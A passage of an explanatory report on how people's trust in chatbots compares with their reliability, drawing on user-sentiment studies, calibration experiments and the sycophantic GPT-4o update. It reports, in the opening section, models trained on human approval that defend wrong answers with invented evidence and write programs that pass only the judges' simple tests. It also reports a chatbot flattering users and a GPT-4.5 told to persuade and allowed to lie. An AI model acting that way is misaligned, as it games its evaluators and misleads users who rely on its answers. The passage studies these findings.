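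Training made the judges accept more answers, but it barely increased the share of answers that were correct. Acceptance rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for the programs. The increase came largely from wrong answers. When the question-answering model was wrong both before and after training, judges accepted 41% of its earlier answers and 65% of its later ones. With a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the figures were 47% and 70%.

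The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and often passed the simple tests that judges were likely to try, but failed on more complicated cases. Wen and colleagues encouraged this by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated how the judges worked but was not based on a record of anyone's preferences.

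Mistakes were likely because the judges had three minutes to check an answer against a passage several thousand words long, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters. A user with more time might catch more errors, and a better model would make fewer. But the tenant has even less information than the judges had, because she has no passage that contains the right answer. The experiment also measured belief in individual answers, not trust in a model. It shows that training can make people more willing to accept a model's answers without making the model more reliable or better at doing what they want.

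### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its default model, and it became more sycophantic. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up and penalised it for answers like those they had given a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

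OpenAI said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which fits the view that people reward agreement. But it called this explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Changes to ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared them with users of the existing version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, people's choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used ChatGPT. The results suggested that people liked the new version. This is consistent with the agreement view, but the update also contained other changes, so users may have liked its fresher information or better memory. Automated tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured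 sycophancy.

OpenAI's expert testers were less happy with the update. They spend time talking to each new model to judge whether it is helpful, respectful and consistent with the company's published principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Their doubts best fit the view that trust depends on shared values, since they were comparing the model with a set of principles. But they were experienced designers employed by OpenAI, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of ordinary users. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the test had liked it.

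OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

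The public objections count against a simple version of the agreement view, in which more agreement always earns more trust. They fit better with the experiments in which flattery backfired once people noticed it. They also fit the view that trust follows shared aims, because a chatbot that encourages an impulsive decision isn't serving the user's aims. And they fit the view that trust follows performance, because praise for a bad business plan is a bad answer.

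Several things could explain why users in the test approved of the update but users in public objected. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, while users may notice flattery only after the chatbot has praised many ordinary ideas. People can also compare their experiences in public. Or the objectors may always have been a minority. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If 5% of them hated the update and most of the rest slightly preferred it, a small test would have given a favourable average, even though 25 million people hated the change.

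This episode is better evidence about alignment than most launches. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and the names ChatGPT and GPT-4o stayed the same. The first people to complain were therefore probably reacting to how the chatbot behaved rather than to publicity, which suggests that users can notice a change in a model's behavior without being told.

It is still not a measurement of trust. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives the number of complaints or reports whether people relied on ChatGPT less that weekend. OpenAI's test before the launch had a better design, because it compared people using two versions of the same product at the same time. If the company had also asked both groups whether they would act on an answer they couldn't check, and asked again a few weeks later, the test would have come close to the experiment needed to answer this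 question.

### Reddit before and after 35 releases

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about chatbots, written between October 2022 and December 2025. For each of 35 releases, it compares posts about the company's models from equally long periods before and after the launch. The length of these periods depended on how often the company released models, and ranged from 25 days for DeepSeek to 131 for xAI. A language model classified each post as positive, negative or neutral towards the chatbot, and scored 0.82 out of 1 when checked against 150 posts labelled by people.

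Sentiment changed significantly around 17 of the 35 releases. The researchers did not correct for running so many tests, but chance alone would produce only about two such results on average. The table shows some of the more distinctive releases, with changes in percentage points.

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | What people discussed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | +1.6 | Features shown at the launch but not yet available |
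| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Worse answers and the removal of older models |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Narrower technical complaints |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming with Claude Code |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | Declining quality and usage limits |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime and comparisons with rivals |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations and Elon Musk |

The changes for GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise in positive posts about Grok 3.

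Most of these reactions fit the view that people trust a chatbot more when it performs better. People were happier when Claude became more useful for programming and less happy when DeepSeek didn't load. But sentiment is not the same as trust, and someone may be furious about a usage limit because she depends on the chatbot.

The study's closest measure of trust is a theme called "Trust & Reliability", which covers posts about errors and outages that reduce people's trust. Its share of posts fell by 10.5 points after GPT-5.1 and by 4.0 points after Claude 4. It also fell after GPT-4o, but Rahimzadeh and colleagues think this was because people had started talking about the missing features instead. A smaller share of complaints about trust may therefore mean only that people are complaining more about other things. The figures for themes are also less reliable than those for sentiment. The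 researchers divided the posts into 365 batches and checked each post only for themes found in its own batch, so a theme's share depends partly on how the posts were divided.

Over the whole period, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from about 27% to 46%, while the share of positive posts hardly changed. Posts about Anthropic's models became more positive and less negative. Both companies' models improved greatly in those years, so improving a model does not reliably make people speak better of it. Expectations may have risen as fast as the models improved, and later users may have been harder to please than the early enthusiasts. These results are compatible with the other large Reddit study, which found only modest shifts in trust around releases.

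### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The reaction to GPT-5 was strong partly because OpenAI removed most users' access to GPT-4o when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and labelled it for signs of dependence on GPT-4o. About 13% of posts described practical dependence, such as a business that used the model for creative work. About 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". The researchers found no signs of dependence in 59% of the posts.

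Lai also tested whether anger about losing a choice went with demands for rights. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. The difference came from the 31 angriest posts, which used words such as "forced"; 16 of them demanded rights. Posts that described the loss less dramatically did so no more often than posts that didn't mention it. Sixteen posts are not much evidence, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. Posts about losing a choice were not reliably more likely to express grief or betrayal, so resentment of OpenAI's decision may have been partly separate from attachment to the model.

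A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers the campaign up to and beyond GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to classify 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, 36.7% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. This was the most common kind of reason, followed by the model's style and the quality of its responses (30.6%), users' rights (29.2%) and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28.2%). A post could count towards two of these.

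The figure for trust should be interpreted cautiously because the category also includes comfort and companionship. A person who missed chatting to GPT-4o at night would count even if she had never relied on its advice. Checks on the classification are also at an early stage. One person reclassified 200 posts, and her agreement with the majority label from five language models on this category had a kappa of 0.62.

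People in the campaign used the word "trust" about both the model and the company. One wrote, "4o isn't just output — it's continuity, trust, and healing for thousands of us." Another told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that removing the model was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". Wu found both uses. The most common main topic, in 15.3% of the posts clear enough to classify, was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could trust it. A change of model can therefore reduce trust in a company among people who still trust the old model.

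The campaign also shows that developers and users can judge alignment differently. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it led to less unhealthy emotional reliance than GPT-4o, and a member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". Yet the campaigners trusted GPT-4o and disliked its replacement. If OpenAI was right, it lost the trust of some of its most devoted users by making the model better aligned. The campaigners would reply that GPT-5 was worse aligned because, unlike GPT-4o, it did not do what they wanted.

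Users may also have been wrong about what had changed. Many described GPT-4o's successors as cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that the successors were less empathetic. If that is correct, the loss of warmth users felt came from some other difference, such as how cautiously the new models responded, or from the loss of a familiar manner.

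### What else changes when a company releases a model

A release is a weak test of whether alignment affects trust because so much changes at once. In August 2025, after a launch that had raised their expectations, ChatGPT users got a more capable model with a different tone and lost the ability to choose the old one. Any of these could have lowered trust. The two sets of posts suggest different causes for the backlash. On Reddit, complaints about declining performance rose by 9.3 points and complaints about removed features by 6.8. On X, posts about attachment were twice as common as posts about practical dependence. This difference may reflect who was posting, since people who join a campaign to save a particular model are likely to be attached to it, while a general forum also attracts people with practical problems, such as code that has stopped working.

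Prices and usage limits change too. Anthropic announced weekly limits about two weeks before it released Claude 4.1 and introduced them about three weeks after the release. A fault also made the model perform worse for several days in late August. The rise in negative posts after the release is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic had aligned the new model. DeepSeek R1 impressed many people who managed to use it, but so many tried that the service kept failing.

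The period before a release can be just as misleading. In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model during sensitive conversations, even if the user had chosen another. This angered many users during the 46-day comparison period before GPT-5.1's release in mid-November, so part of the apparent recovery afterward may have been that anger fading. Long comparison periods can also hide short episodes. The flattering GPT-4o update came within two weeks of the releases of GPT-4.1 and o3, so the periods after both releases include it. Negative posts about OpenAI's models became slightly rarer in those periods, even though they include the weekend when OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

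Finally, the people who post are self-selected. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's sample, and anyone who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag #keep4o. The mix of people posting can also change quickly. Posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 in the 25 days before R1 to 2,253 in the 25 days after it. If 1,900 newcomers who can't get a chatbot to load join 100 satisfied regulars, the average opinion drops sharply even though none of the regulars has changed their mind.

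## Where trust exceeds reliability

A user whose trust stays the same through every update may still trust the chatbot about as much as it deserves. To find out, researchers have to compare her trust with how often the chatbot is right. They usually ask people how likely an answer is to be correct, which measures belief, or record whether people accept it, which measures reliance. Neither is quite the same as trust, but both are easy to compare with a chatbot's accuracy.

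### Comparing acceptance with accuracy

Suppose tenants ask a chatbot 100 questions about deposits, and it answers 70 correctly. The tenants accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The developer then releases a version that is more persuasive but no more accurate, and the tenants now accept 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

| | Original version | More persuasive version |
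|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 66.5 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All answers accepted | 81 | 93.5 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 22% | 29% |
| Right answers rejected | 7 | 3.5 |

The tenants rely too much on the original version, since they accept 81 answers when only 70 are right. But they can partly tell good answers from bad ones, an ability they almost lose with the second version. The company's records would show greater reliance after the update, and a survey would probably show greater trust. Similarly, judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more answers after the model's preference training, mainly because they accepted more wrong ones.

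The harm depends on how much a mistake costs. The persuasive version leads the tenants to accept 3.5 more right answers and nine more wrong ones. If accepting a right answer gains a tenant £200, the update leaves tenants worse off overall when accepting a wrong one costs more than about £78. A tenant who sues and loses could easily pay more than that.

Well-calibrated trust requires people to know which answers to doubt, as well as how many. If a chatbot gets 70 of 100 answers right, a tenant who accepts 70 at random will accept the right number, but on average she will accept 21 wrong answers and reject 21 right ones.

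### What models know and what users think they know

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it calculates a probability for each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the answer and a fluent explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' confidence with the judgments of 122 people in the US, who each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions on subjects such as physics and history, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

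People's estimates of whether the model's answers were right were poorly calibrated. Good calibration would mean that about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right. With GPT-3.5, people's confidence differed from the model's accuracy by an average of about 29 percentage points, mostly because they were too confident. Those who thought they knew a subject well did no better than the rest.

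People were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the models' own confidence is higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while people's confidence is higher for it only about 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about their mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

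In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and more confident in answers with longer explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave no reasons. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes, so a developer could increase trust just by making answers longer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may encourage longer explanations because people tend to prefer them.

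Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many questions that were hard for the models, to get a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated them. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

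### Medical answers

Mistakes in medical advice are even harder to spot without medical knowledge. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

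| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers and the doctors' answers did not differ reliably in score, and people's willingness to follow the advice did not differ reliably across the three groups. In another experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and their accuracy was about the same as chance.

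However, the "low-accuracy" group could include correct answers. An answer went into that group if one doctor said "yes" and three said "maybe", even though nobody had called it inaccurate. The doctors' answers were hasty website posts, some of them garbled, and people found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. This probably lowered their ratings. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and GPT-3 is far weaker than current models. The more worrying result is that people without medical training trusted the answers doctors doubted almost as much as the ones doctors approved.

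### Answers about the news

The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, found in research with the BBC that chatbots also make many mistakes about the news. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common of these, affecting 31% of answers, was poor sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a news organisation that had not made it. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

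The EBU and BBC report significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, but in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's answers. The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. A BBC study from February of that year found significant problems in 51% of answers, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives a later figure of 37%. The later figure probably covers only part of the international study, since the overall figure was 45%. These figures are now more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

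These error rates are hard to compare with trust because they depend on what counts as an error. ASIS International reports that 81% of the answers had some problem, however small. A reader just checking who won an election may not mind a missing source, but a journalist planning to quote the answer will. Most people in Enock and Margetts's survey trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections, but this does not show that they trusted them too much, because "somewhat" may be the right amount of trust in a source that makes a major mistake in one answer out of five.

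### When a chatbot gives faulty advice

Experiments can measure overtrust more directly, because researchers decide which answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In the experiment, 238 participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others.

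People with access to a chatbot consulted it on about half the puzzles, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They solved 71% of the puzzles when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones, compared with 46% for people without a chatbot.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answers by themselves. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, much more than their accuracy did. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. However, they answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected what they said.

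A chatbot can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI, but only 6% when they could ask for its advice. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

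These people were not necessarily careless. In some of the experiments they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so it made sense to answer whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Their mistake was believing the chatbot, which they had little reason to doubt. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. The experiments show what happens when a chatbot fails without warning, but they don't measure how often current chatbots fail.

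*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether several bad answers make people suspicious. Students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which always disagreed with them on the last one. Among students who weren't told the correct answers, the assistant changed the minds of 89% after arguing for the wrong answer four times in a row, compared with 90% when it had been right every time.

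The last question was the one each student had felt least sure about, so they had little reason to resist. In a later experiment, the researchers chose a question that each student had answered correctly and very confidently. The assistant that had always been wrong still talked 48% of students out of the right answer, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so an ordinary chatbot would probably mislead fewer students.

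Still, people in these experiments had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table also includes Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions.

| Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, when people consulted the chatbot | 93% | 80% |
| Zheng and colleagues, assistant that answered at once | 61% | 39% |
| Zheng and colleagues, assistant that asked questions first | 76% | 52% |
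| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, first question, when the assistant disagreed | 84% | 57% |

The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but in every row people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by 13 to 27 percentage points. The harm from their mistakes depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If people follow 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and the chatbot is right half the time, about 46% of the answers they follow are wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, only about 4% are. Habits that look reckless in an experiment may therefore be reasonable with an accurate chatbot, as long as a rare mistake isn't very harmful.

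### How one good answer affects trust in the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so people judge it by the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a computer model to predict many of them.

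A model can cause more errors because it is more capable. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who tries the first learns to use it only for arithmetic, and all its answers are right. Someone who sees the second solve advanced problems may assume that it can do all mathematics. If she asks it 100 questions on each of the three subjects, it will get the 100 on basic calculus wrong. She also gets 100 more right answers than the first user, so she is worse off only if the harm from the wrong answers outweighs the benefit of the extra right ones.

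Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they used their predictions of people's beliefs to evaluate real models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people became too confident in them after a short interaction. This was a simulation with models that are now old, but it suggests why a tenant might trust a chatbot's legal advice after it has written her a good letter. People don't always generalise so freely. The Edinburgh students, for example, trusted ChatGPT much less to find sources than to summarise or explain.

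### Conversations that users rated highly

Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer. Many people also ask chatbots questions that have none, such as whether to leave a partner, and they can trust the answers too much there too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to look for conversations that could "disempower" users, meaning give them false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values.

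Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for these conversations with the share for all rated conversations.

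| Kind of disempowerment | Example | Ratings when it seemed possible | Ratings when it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that strangers are spying on the user | Above average | Above average |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude decides whether the user's partner is a bad person | Above average | Below average |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes every message in a romance, and the user sends them | Above average | Below average |

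The last column suggests that people withdraw their approval when they notice the harm. Users who regretted sending messages Claude had written often said so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". People who had adopted a false belief usually still held it, so they saw no reason to complain. This resembles the experiments in which people kept trusting a bad adviser until someone told them the right answers.

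However, the ratings are weak evidence of overtrust. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the part that helped her and ignored the rest. She also never saw a more cautious reply to the same message, so we don't know how she would have rated one. Someone who asks for a ready-made apology to her sister may give a thumbs-up just because she got one. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference in ratings, since Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in every subject area.

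Anthropic's classifiers also had to judge from the text alone what might happen to people. On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a fairly loose standard because there were only four levels. A conversation could also disempower someone without containing any errors, since Claude may give good advice to a person who has stopped making her own decisions.

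### People who reject good answers

Undertrust gets less attention, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that relying too little on AI can do as much harm as relying too much. Undertrust is also harder to observe, because a tenant who ignores good advice may never learn that she could have had her money back, whereas one who accepts bad advice may end up in court.

Some people override a chatbot when it is correct. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. The models did worse on the questions where people chose a different answer than on the rest, so people had some sense of when to doubt them. But on those questions, people's own answers were slightly less accurate than the models', at 33% compared with 39%.

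Others trust an answer less because they think an AI wrote it. Shekar and colleagues told some people that a doctor had written the answers and others that an AI had. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The label made no reliable difference to their trust in the less accurate AI answers. Doctors showed a stronger bias. Six who did not know the source rated GPT-3's answers about as highly as other doctors' answers, while three who did know rated GPT-3's lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. These were different doctors, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

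The same people can trust a chatbot too much and too little. When the assistant in Zheng and colleagues' experiment answered at once, people accepted many of its faulty answers but also failed to accept 39% of the correct ones. A general warning to trust chatbots less would have led people to accept fewer faulty answers, but also fewer correct ones.

### What improves people's judgement

The most promising remedies help people tell which answers to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues tested one by matching the wording of an explanation to the model's confidence, so that it began with "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. People's estimates became better calibrated, and they got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers got this result by selecting cases from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match, rather than by running a new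 experiment.

Feedback on past answers can also reduce misplaced trust. When the students talking to GPT-4.5 learned the correct answer after each question, the assistant that had always been wrong talked only 21% of them out of an answer they were sure of, compared with 48% of those without feedback. But the assistant that had always been right until then persuaded 67%, compared with 38% without feedback. Its record had given students good reason to trust it, so more of them accepted its first false answer.

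Money makes people somewhat more careful. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and found out at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, this raised the share of faulty advice people rejected from 20% to 42%. Because they got the bonus and the feedback together, it isn't clear which mattered more. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback and reminded people of the money before every question. People asked for the AI's advice less often and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. But they still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people who had no AI.

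Outside a laboratory, few people get such quick feedback. Even if a court rejects the tenant's claim, she won't know whether she lost because of the chatbot's advice or because her landlord had better photographs. She would benefit more from a chatbot whose wording shows when an answer is doubtful, provided she can ask someone else, such as a housing charity. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, people recognised more of the doubtful answers, but their own answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know the subject either.
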